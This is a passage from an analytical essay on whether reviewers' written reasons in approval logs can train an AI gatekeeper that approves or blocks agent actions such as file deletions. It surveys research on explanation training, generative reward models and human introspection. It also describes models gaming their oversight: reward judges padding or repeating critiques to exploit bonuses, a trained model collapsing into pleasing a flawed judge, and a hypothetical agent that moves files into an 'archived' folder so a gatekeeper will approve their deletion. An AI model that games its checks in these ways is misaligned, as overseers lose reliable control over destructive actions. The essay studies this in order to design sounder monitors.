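The unchanging sentence didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from longer examples alone. But training on reasons taken from other prompts with the same verdict still produced 60% of the gain. So if accuracy rises after a developer adds engineers' rationales, that doesn't show that the gatekeeper has learned the engineers' principles. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found a similar effect in models that rate conversations. Training on explanations helped in all 18 of their comparisons, but training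 on some random sequences of words from the same vocabulary also helped.

The four-point gain may also be too high. Alderete and colleagues later found that the verdict-only model scored 1.7 points higher with a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. They didn't retrain the version with reasons at that rate. The gain also came from training with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, including reasons raised the score by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

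Even the best version of the small model was a poor gatekeeper on unfamiliar prompts, blocking 29.1% of the harmless ones. The language model that wrote the reasons, which is about 20 times larger, blocked only 2–3% of them when the researchers asked it for a verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on large models with written instructions. Logged reasons would have to improve on a gatekeeper like that to be worth using, and the fact that they beat a small classifier trained on decisions alone is weak evidence that they would.

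Writing a reason before each verdict has another drawback when false blocks must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with false blocks limited to 1%, a fine-tuned classifier caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning tended to make the model nearly certain, even when it was wrong. In one case, the model's estimate of the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote its reasoning.

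Zhu and colleagues found better calibration, but they measured confidence differently. They compared ten separate attempts, whereas Chegini and colleagues used the probability of the verdict after a single piece of reasoning. A gatekeeper that reasons in writing may need several attempts before its confidence is a useful guide to what it should escalate.

### Showing past reasons at decision time

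A developer can also leave the reasons in the log and retrieve relevant ones for each new case. If an agent proposes deleting `/srv/builds/nightly`, the software might show the gatekeeper the engineer's old approval and the reason for it. Retrieval makes mistakes easier to correct. If someone discovers that the archive held irreplaceable installers, they can remove or amend the entry, whereas a model trained on it would probably need retraining.

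Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied a version of this method in which the model weighs several past explanations:

*p*(verdict | action) = Σ *p*(verdict | action, *e*) × *p*(*e* | action)

Here *e* is a retrieved explanation, and *p*(*e* | action) is the weight the software gives it, based on how closely it matches the new case. Suppose the software retrieves two explanations. The engineer's has a weight of 0.7 and makes approval 90% likely. The other, that a build folder once contained the only copy of a customer's installer, has a weight of 0.3 and makes approval 10% likely. The combined probability of approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, which would justify escalating the case.

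Hase and Bansal classify explanations as inputs, targets or priors. Retrieved reasons are inputs, and reasons the model learns to write are targets. They classify the highlight constraint as a prior, meaning that it makes some versions of the model more likely than others before the model sees the labels. They chose to study inputs partly because several earlier attempts to use explanations as targets had not improved accuracy.

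One study used an invented task with a hidden rule to find out when explanations help. Each case was a list of 20 numbers, and the model had to say whether one number appeared more often than another. A code at the start of the list, one of 500, determined which two numbers to compare. For example, one code might mean that the model should check whether 80 appeared more often than 40. The explanations gave the code and the two numbers that went with it.

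With 5,000 training cases and no explanations, the model was right about 62% of the time. Using ten times as many cases raised its accuracy to 87%, but retrieving explanations for the original 5,000 raised it to 98%. When the researchers removed the code from the cases, the software could no longer find the relevant explanations, and accuracy fell to about 55%. An approval log would need something similar, such as folder or project names, to connect a new action to the right past reasons.

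The same method produced no statistically significant gain on three real datasets with human-written explanations, with accuracy changing by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points. One dataset had more than 500,000 explanations of why one sentence does or does not follow from another. In a typical example, the first sentence describes a baby with a guitar and the second describes a blonde baby, and the explanation is that not all babies are blonde.

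Hase and Bansal did not show the model the explanation for the case it was judging, because explanations often reveal the answer. For example, the rationale "We can regenerate them" strongly implies approval. If a developer includes an entry's own rationale when testing a gatekeeper, the gatekeeper can score well just by inferring the decision from it.

The remaining option is to reward the model when its own reasons match the person's. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model doesn't have to copy the person's wording.

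### What a reason has to add

Based on these results, Hase and Bansal propose six conditions for explanations to help. The most basic is that the explanation helps the model infer something relevant better than it could from the case alone. The explanation must also be relevant to new cases, the software must be able to connect it to them, and the model must be able to interpret it. The last two conditions are that the classifier and the retrieval software each work reasonably well before the other starts training. The researchers suspect that the real datasets failed at least one condition, but they couldn't say which.

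A reason in an approval log meets the basic condition only if it supplies something the gatekeeper can't easily infer from the action and the verdict. Whether it does depends on the model. The classifier that Zaidan and colleagues used had no information about English beyond its training reviews, so a highlight on "badly put together" gave it a lot of new information. A large language model has already learned that companies can usually rebuild old build files, so the engineer's sentence would add little beyond the approval itself.

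An approver might instead write, "The nightly job recreates everything in this folder, and the customer installers are in `/srv/releases`." Wang and colleagues say no model can supply local facts of this kind, and these would help with many later decisions about both folders. They could stop being true next month, which is a reason to retrieve them with their date rather than train them into the model's weights. Hase and Bansal expected explanations of common knowledge to become less useful as models learned more, but they also expected better models to make more use of a good explanation. If they were right, a modern gatekeeper has most to gain from local facts like these.

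Even a specific reason may not stop the model from learning a shortcut. In the number task, Hase and Bansal made an irrelevant pair of numbers always give the same answer as the relevant pair during training. Explanations then didn't help the model choose the relevant pair. Hase and Bansal used a 2019 language model, and current models are much better at following explanations, so the problem may be smaller now. But if every approved deletion in a log is under `/srv/builds`, a gatekeeper could still learn to trust the path and ignore whether the files are replaceable. Adding a few denied deletions from the same folder, with reasons, would make that shortcut less reliable.

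A company can use Alderete and colleagues' comparison to check whether its own reasons meet the basic condition. It would train one gatekeeper on the decisions alone, one on the decisions with their own reasons, and one on the decisions with reasons shuffled among entries that had the same decision. If the shuffled reasons work as well as the real ones, the gatekeeper isn't learning anything from what the engineers wrote about each case.

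## Do automated judges trained on human reasons judge better?

The strongest evidence for rewarding a model when its reasons match a person's comes from generative reward models. These are language models trained to judge outputs by writing an assessment and then a verdict. They usually read a request and two answers, and pick the answer people would prefer. Developers use their verdicts to train other models.

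In 2026, several teams found that judges picked the better answer more often when training also rewarded good reasons. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about six percentage points, and none of the judges had to approve or block an agent's action.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Outcome-only training rewards a judge whenever its verdict matches the human verdict, whatever reasons it gives. This works well in maths, where a model rarely reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. But a judge that chooses between two answers is right half the time by guessing. A gatekeeper that can only approve or block has the same problem, and if the log is mostly approvals, it can match most of the human verdicts by always approving.

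*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges are right for poor reasons by comparing their critiques with those of human annotators. When the judges picked the right answer, their critiques missed the annotators' main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. In one example, a judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and called both factually correct. The human annotator had preferred it because the other answer contained historical errors.

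Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness: a correct verdict supported by wrong or irrelevant reasons. They measure it as a share of the correct verdicts:

Spurious correctness = correct verdicts with mismatched reasons ÷ all correct verdicts

They used it to compare two judges that looked equally good on three standard tests.

| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
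| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of science, coding and general tasks, but the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues think this second copy had learned to produce whatever superficial features RRM-32B rewarded.

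Something similar could happen to a gatekeeper that approves deletions because the word "archived" appears in the path. It may agree with every past decision in the log, but an agent that tries other routes after each block could end up moving files into a folder called `archived` and deleting them there. The risk would be greater if the developer trained the agent with the gatekeeper running, because training would reinforce whatever the gatekeeper approved.

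Two judges can differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that spurious correctness caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues also tested how well the judges' test scores predicted the performance of models trained with those judges. Accuracy predicted it weakly, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of cases in which both the verdict and the reasons were right had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But with only about seven judges, one collapse can produce most of the correlation.

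The reference reasons used to decide whether a judge's reasons were right were also largely machine-made. Two of the three tests record only verdicts, so the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which answer had won and asked it to explain why. For the third, HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged comments from several human reviewers. It then graded whether each judge's reasons matched these references. When tested as a judge, it had by far the lowest spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as one would expect if its outputs mostly agree with each other. Human annotators largely agreed with its matching on 53 cases, but they checked whether two explanations matched, not whether the reference gave the true reason.

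### Turning people's reasons into a score

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, relied on reasons that people wrote. Their data came from a public collection by the chip company NVIDIA, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It contains about 40,000 pairs of answers, and several people explained their preference for each pair. The scoring has four steps:

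1. GPT-5 splits the reviewers' comments into separate points, each about one specific problem, and discards vague remarks such as "better overall".
2. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0, for a point the judge missed or contradicted, to 1, for a point it fully covered.
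4. Software chooses the set of matches with the highest total. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times.

Rationale consistency is the share of the human points that the judge's reasons recover, averaged over *N* cases:

Rationale consistency = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ / *H*ₖ

*S*ₖ is the highest total for case *k*, and *H*ₖ is the number of human points in that case.

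In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, telling people to play in advance to relieve stress. The reviewers noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and was too long, and that answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred B, as the reviewers had, but o3 gave three of the reviewers' four points as reasons, while o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check A's length.

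The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human points. The models' reasons that didn't match a human point may still be correct, because reviewers who write a sentence or two will leave out some valid points.

For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

*R* = *R*(rationale) × *R*(outcome)

*R*(outcome) is 1 if the verdict matches the human one and 0 otherwise. *R*(rationale) is the average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons:

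*R*(rationale) = Σ *P*ₖ *I*ₖ / *H*

*I*ₖ is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise. *P*ₖ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match, and *H* is the number of human points.

Suppose a careful reviewer blocked the deletion of `/srv/builds/archive` for two reasons: the folder holds installers that customers still use, and nobody has a backup. A gatekeeper also blocks the command and lists three reasons. If its first and third reasons match the reviewer's, it scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If its second and third match, it scores (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58, because the reason that doesn't match comes first. If it approves the command, it scores 0 regardless of its reasons.

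The judge makes eight attempts at each case, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, so a gatekeeper with this fault could explain why a deletion is dangerous and then approve it.

### What the human reasons added

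Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models both ways, changing only the reward. They tested the trained models on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge can detect subtle differences between answers, and JudgeBench, which has harder questions of knowledge and logic.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
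| Qwen3-14B | Outcome and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

These substantial gains are more convincing than a rise in rationale consistency would be, because the tests score only verdicts and don't come from the NVIDIA data. The judges must have learned something more useful than how to imitate NVIDIA's annotators.

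RM-Bench's safety section is the part closest to gatekeeping, and the gains there were small. The smaller judge improved from 91.7% to 93.2%, and the larger one scored 93.6% with either kind of training.

Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons worse. Before training, the judge recovered 25.1% of the human points in the NVIDIA data. Outcome-only training reduced this to 21.1%, and training on reasons raised it to 37.2%. Judges trained either way earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would not have noticed the difference in their reasons.

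The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97% under outcome-only training. With human reasons in the reward, it fell to 0.05%. Some of that fall probably comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5 had kept only points about problems, and a judge can't match a list of problems with praise. But vague and uncheckable reasons also became rare.

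The judge's reasons improved much less on other material. On creative writing reviewed by a different group of people, rationale consistency rose from 23.9% before training to 25.3%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points compared with 12.1 on the NVIDIA data. Outcome-only training lowered it to 16.8%, so the human reasons mainly prevented a decline. A gatekeeper trained on one team's reasons might likewise learn that team's concerns but become little better at identifying another team's.

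### When most decisions have no reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues had reasons for only some decisions, as a developer with an approval log would. They had human critiques for about 36,000 comparisons and only verdicts for another 128,000. They gave the judge a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if its critique also shared enough of the human critique's main points.

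On a smaller dataset, they first gave the bonus where a human critique existed and rewarded only the verdict elsewhere. The resulting judge was worse than one trained only on verdicts, which they attribute to conflicting rewards. A log that has reasons for rejections but not for approvals would mix rewards in the same way.

Their solution was a second model that learns from the human critiques to predict the bonus, and then supplies it for the comparisons that have none. It keeps learning during training, because the judge's style of critique changes. With this addition, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven tests, compared with 61.6% for outcome-only training. (The paper gives 64.8% as the higher figure, but the seven scores it lists don't average to that.)

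The judges also exploited the bonus. In an early version, the bonus depended on how many of the human points the judge recovered, so the judge learned to write far too many points. The researchers switched to a score that also penalises irrelevant points. After long training, the judge began to repeat the same critique, so the researchers had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition. A gatekeeper rewarded for matching engineers' reasons could similarly learn to list every conceivable risk of every command.

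Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to extract more from a small number of human critiques. They used 12,000 comparisons with critiques and 48,000 with verdicts alone. One helper model learns from the critiques to write a checklist for any new case, setting out the points that a good critique should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the score is:

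*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

If the judge gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 6/9, or 0.67. This score is added to the reward for a correct verdict, and the judge doesn't receive it if the verdict is wrong. If all its attempts at a case reach the wrong verdict, the judge is shown which points one of those attempts missed or misstated, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. After training, the judge works without either helper.

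The first helper also keeps learning on the 48,000 comparisons that have only verdicts. It earns a reward when its checklist scores critiques that reached the right verdict higher than those that reached the wrong one.

Judges trained on human reasons had higher average accuracy on seven tests than judges trained only on outcomes. The averages were 69.2% and 65.9% for a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 70.3% and 67.4% for a 12-billion-parameter judge.

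When Li and colleagues retested the two earlier methods on these models, neither clearly beat outcome-only training. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues scored 65.9% and 66.6%, and that of Wang, Wang and colleagues scored 66.3% and 67.2%. The first method was at a disadvantage, since it needs human reasons and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons. Matching outcome-only training with a fifth of the data may be a good result, but the researchers didn't try outcome-only training on the same 12,000. Still, the first method's six-point gain in its original study may depend on having human reasons for every case.

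Li and colleagues then tested the larger judge with parts of their method removed. When they scored critiques only on the 12,000 cases with human reasons, average accuracy was 67.4%, the same as with outcome-only training. When they used checklists everywhere but stopped training the helper after it had learned from the human critiques, accuracy was 66.7%. People's criteria therefore became useful on other data only after the helper had adjusted them to fit the correct verdicts there. With an approval log, the helper would adjust them to fit reviewers' recorded decisions, including careless approvals.

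### Does a person have to write the reasons?

Rewarding good reasoning may help even when no human reasons are available. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that a judge's reasons can differ from a person's and still be valid, or resemble them and rest on a false claim. They therefore check the reasons directly. Their software breaks a judge's argument into claims and asks three questions:

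- Does the text support each claim, and does each conclusion follow from the claims before it?
- Do the claims cover the important differences between the two answers?
- Taken together, do the claims support the verdict?

Each question produces a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the cube root of their product, so one very low score pulls the overall score down even if the other two are high. When several attempts reach the same correct verdict, training favours the one with the best argument. This training used no human reasons, and it raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 60.9% to 64.1%.

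The table compares these results. Each team used its own tests, so only the two accuracy figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Judge | Outcome only | With rewards for reasons | Source of the reference reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% | People |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 61.6% | 63.4% | People, for 22% of cases |
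| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% | Mostly Gemini 3 Pro |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% | People, for 20% of cases |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 64.1% | None |

The judge with no reference reasons improved about as much as most of the others, so some of the benefit must come from rewarding good arguments in general. But two results suggest that people's reasons add a further benefit.

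Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 comparisons and verdicts. The judge's accuracy and the quality of its own critiques both rose as they added more human critiques. This is the best evidence in these studies that human reasons help, because only the critiques changed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed and asked other models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time on its own and 92% when it compared the main points with those in a human critique. The accuracy of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, rose from 49% to 86%. The human critiques evidently contained information the models had not worked out themselves, but the sample is small and newer models may need less help.

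All of the judges in these experiments were also fairly small. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter judge that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained, averaged 73.0% on their seven tests. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, scored 74.6% with only written instructions. Nobody has shown that rewarding human-like reasons would improve a large model with a long written policy, like the gatekeepers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

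### From comparing answers to approving actions

NVIDIA's annotators worked under much better conditions than most people who answer approval prompts. Three to five of them independently compared each pair, and each wrote 10 to 50 words to justify their choice. They could search the web to check facts but couldn't use a language model. Those who judged code had worked as software engineers. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if even those were far apart.

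The engineer in the sample log entry was alone, had other work to do and answered in six seconds. Their reason, "Old build files, we can regenerate them", is seven words, below NVIDIA's minimum, and they may have thought of it only after deciding. A company with one reviewer per action also can't compare several people's answers to discard outliers.

The engineer's reason would cause another problem for the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which instructs GPT-5 to keep only points about errors or problems. A reason for approving something usually doesn't mention any, so the list of human points would be empty and the formula for rationale consistency would divide by zero. Reasons for rejecting an action fit the method much better. For example, Microsoft's invented manager, who corrected the amount of a refund, identified a specific error that a model could learn to find.

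A developer could change the instructions so that GPT-5 also extracts the conditions that make an action acceptable. The engineer's reason would then yield two points, that the folder contains old build files and that the company can regenerate them. But a gatekeeper could earn the reward by asserting both points about any folder with "builds" in its name. In the advertising example, the judge could verify its reasons by counting characters in the text it was given. A gatekeeper would need to be able to list the folder's contents and find out how the company produces them, and the reward would have to depend on whether it had done so.

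Approval logs are also far less balanced than the comparisons. In NVIDIA's data, annotators preferred the first answer about as often as the second, whereas OpenAI's reviewer approved nearly every permission request in its sample. If the logged decision is "approved" and a gatekeeper approves the action in all eight of its attempts, every attempt earns the same reward, so the gatekeeper learns nothing from that case in outcome-only training.

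Scores for reasons would still separate those attempts. Li and colleagues show that when every verdict is correct, the training signal for attempt *k* is:

*A*ₖ = *λ*(*q*ₖ − *q̄*)

Here *q*ₖ is the score for that attempt's reasons, *q̄* is the average score over all the attempts, and *λ* is the weight the developer gives to reasons. If almost every decision in the log is an approval, most of the training signal could come from this term. That may be the best argument for collecting reasons with approvals. But the gatekeeper would mostly learn to explain approvals well. It would block more dangerous actions only if it also learned to notice when the usual explanation is false, for example when an archive can't be regenerated.

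None of these studies tested for that. NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe requests and answers before the annotators saw them, so the annotators wrote little about danger in their reasons. The studies also report how accurately judges choose between answers, whereas a gatekeeper needs high recall with very few false blocks. Accuracy can improve while recall at a low rate of false blocks gets worse, as happened with Chegini and colleagues' safety classifiers.

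## Do the reasons people write explain the decisions they made?

Rewarding a gatekeeper for matching an engineer's reasons makes most sense if those reasons led to the decision. The engineer who wrote "Old build files, we can regenerate them" may have approved the deletion for that reason, or may have approved it because the word "archived" looked harmless and then written something sensible in the box. A post-hoc rationale is a reason someone composes after deciding. A rationale is faithful if it states what led to the decision, and merely plausible if it just sounds as if it does.

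### Reasons that a stranger could have given

People are often poor at telling the real reasons for a decision from plausible ones, even when the decision was their own. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

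In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning a pair like "ocean–moon" doubled the chance of a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

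Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would normally cause such a choice, rather than by looking back at how they decided. If this is right, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should come up with the same reasons.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction with an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated the applicant in four ways, and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured each detail's actual influence by comparing ratings from participants who had seen it with ratings from those who hadn't. They also asked observers who had not read the file to guess the influence of each detail. In the table, a correlation of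 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and real influence | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants correctly identified what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows that good grades should count, but the observers were just as accurate. For the other ratings, participants' reports had little to do with what had influenced them, but still resembled the observers' guesses.

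This evidence has weaknesses. Each correlation comes from only five details, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics who later reanalysed the job application data found signs that participants did have some insight into their own reasoning.

Just as position influenced which stockings people chose, the button the software highlights and the number of earlier prompts can influence whether someone approves a request. An engineer is unlikely to write "this was my fortieth request today", even if that explains the approval.

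### Defending a choice that someone else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

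Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Even counting those who mentioned a swap in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some people cited a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. A few described the face they had chosen, such as by praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so their explanations sometimes included part of the original reason.

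The reasons averaged 38 characters for swapped choices and 33 for real ones. A rule like Microsoft's, that reasons be longer than 20 characters, would not help tell the two apart.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) raises the main recent objection, that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. In two experiments with 64 people, the researchers ran the test on a computer, without a card trick, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened more after swapped pictures whether or not the participant reported the swap. Pupils might react to something a person isn't fully aware of, but other evidence suggests that social pressure affects whether people report a swap. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less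 reliable.

If this objection is right, people know their own choices better than the experiment suggests, but their stated reasons are no more reliable. Participants who noticed the swap and said nothing were giving reasons for a choice they knew they hadn't made. A reviewer who believes the company expects an approval could likewise give reasons for an approval they don't agree with.

### When people report accurately

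*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had relied on questions that people couldn't answer from memory. A shopper can't remember how they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order, because they never considered it. According to Ericsson and Simon, people can accurately report what they were paying attention to if someone asks them a specific question straight away. If they never had the information in mind, or it has faded, they infer an answer.

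The two sides interpret one experiment differently. The psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he questioned them. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people don't know where their ideas come from. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who remembered reaching the answer in several steps mentioned the hint, so the people who left it out were those who got the answer all at once.

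Both accounts predict that people will give accurate reasons when they apply an explicit rule. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people's stated reasons matched where they put the card in all but two of 1,962 trials. Nisbett and Wilson expected car mechanics and university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate too, because they learn rules for their decisions. An engineer who checks a deletion against a written policy can probably say which rule determined their decision.

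The judgments of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers are closer to an engineer's work than a choice between stockings is. Researchers used these professionals' decisions to estimate how much weight they gave each piece of information, then compared the estimates with the weights the professionals reported. Nisbett and Wilson report that the studies found serious discrepancies, but that nearly all also found some correspondence. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues use a newer version of this method that allows for people choosing in different ways. A company could try it on a reviewer who has answered several hundred approval prompts.

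Approval prompts meet some of Ericsson and Simon's conditions for accurate verbal reports, because the engineer has just read the command and the box for a reason appears within seconds. But people who repeat a task many times come to do it automatically, and then have fewer intermediate thoughts to report.

People also leave out some of what they know when they write down their reasons. In one study that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to sort items into groups and wrote down their rules, using about eight words on average. A week later they sorted the items again from their own notes. Their results agreed more closely with those of strangers using the same notes than with their own original sorting. Agreement was high throughout, so the notes captured most of what people knew. The engineer may likewise have thought about a backup, even though the written reason doesn't mention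 one.

### What annotators' reasons contain

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether the words that people highlight to justify a label are enough for a model to predict it. They used two measures, both based on the probability *p* that a model assigns to its own prediction:

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(highlights only))

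Comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(highlights removed))

Suppose a gatekeeper puts the probability of approval at 0.90 from the whole sample entry, 0.85 from the words "archived builds" alone, and 0.50 from everything except those words. The sufficiency is 0.95, so the two words are nearly enough to produce the prediction. The comprehensiveness is 0.40, so the gatekeeper partly depends on them but can also base approval on other parts of the entry.

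Across six datasets, the highlights often scored poorly. One annotator checking an album's release year left the album's title out of the highlight, which scored 0.005 for sufficiency. Comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the most accurate of the four models tested. Yet on four of the datasets, that model did better with the highlights alone than with the full text, either straight away or after training on highlights. Selecting the relevant words can therefore help a model even when the selection is incomplete.

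In one dataset that resembles an approval log, annotators highlighted any personal attacks they found in comments by Wikipedia editors. They had almost nothing to highlight in harmless comments, because the evidence for the label was the absence of an attack. The highlights for these comments were barely more informative to the model than a blank. Reviewers likewise approve many actions because nothing looked dangerous, and a gatekeeper can learn very little from that reason, even when it is honest.

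Neither measure can show that a reason is faithful. The reason "archived builds" could score highly because those words usually appear with approvals, even if this engineer never noticed that the builds were archived.

Tan (2021) points out in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that researchers use "explanation" for different things. It can mean evidence, which is a part of the input that supports the label, such as "archived builds". It can also mean a mechanism, which explains how the evidence leads to the label. The engineer's "we can regenerate them" is part of a mechanism, although it leaves out how the engineer knows this. Or it can mean a procedure, which gives steps that somebody else could follow, such as approving the deletion if the build settings list every file in the folder as output.

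People who give the right label can't always explain the mechanism behind it, just as most drivers know that turning the key starts the car but couldn't explain why in detail. People also readily explain wrong labels, so a fluent reason is weak evidence of a correct decision. Tan considers this a particular concern when the right answer depends on events that people may predict badly. Whether a deletion is safe depends on such events.

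Reasons can still contain information that labels don't. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged whether a statement followed from a caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph that the caption described. They wrote a reason with each label. The paper compares 850 pairs of answers, all from cases where the pattern of disagreement among annotators had changed. In 234 pairs the annotator kept the same label and a similar reason, and in 157 they kept the label but changed the reason. The reasons in those 157 pairs reflected the new evidence when the labels didn't, although a post-hoc reason would also change when there was something new to cite.

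Riedler and colleagues also note that the people who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, a widely used dataset, had not chosen the labels. Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from using this dataset's more than 500,000 explanations. Like the observers in the job application experiment, the writers had to explain other people's judgements. That may not be why the explanations failed to help, but it makes the result a poor guide to what a reviewer's own reasons could add.

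### When a reason adds information

Whether a reason adds anything to the log depends on what its writer knew. Suppose the engineer knew only what the log records. A colleague who saw the same entry and the word "approved" could have written the same reason. In that case:

*p*(safe | action, decision, reason) = *p*(safe | action, decision)

Here "action" includes everything the reviewer saw. The two probabilities are equal because the engineer would have written the same sentence even if the folder had held the only copies of the installers.

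A model trained on many such entries learns only which reason people usually give when they approve a deletion. Lai and colleagues' reference reasons have the same limitation, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of them after being given the winning answer.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained one model to write each annotator's reason from a text and the label the annotator had already chosen. They report that a score for agreement with the annotators' labels rose from 70.5 to 92.3 out of 100. But this is weak evidence that training on the reasons improved the model's judgment, because its training prompts already contained the label it had to justify.

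Reasons like these may still teach a small model general knowledge, which could be why machine-written reasons helped Alderete and colleagues' classifier. But the model can't learn from them whether this folder is an exception.

Now suppose the engineer set up the nightly job that fills the folder and knows the job can recreate every file there. The reason they write can then add information about safety, but only if it includes something a colleague who was guessing wouldn't have written.

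In a hypothetical set of 100 approvals of similar deletions, 95 were safe. Engineers who knew the folder made 40 of them, all safe, and engineers who were guessing made the other 60, of which 55 were safe. If everyone wrote "we can regenerate them", the estimated chance that a deletion was safe would stay at 95% after reading the reason. If those who knew the folder named the job that recreates the files, and those who guessed wrote only the general phrase, none of the deletions with a specific reason would be unsafe, compared with about 8% of those with the general one.

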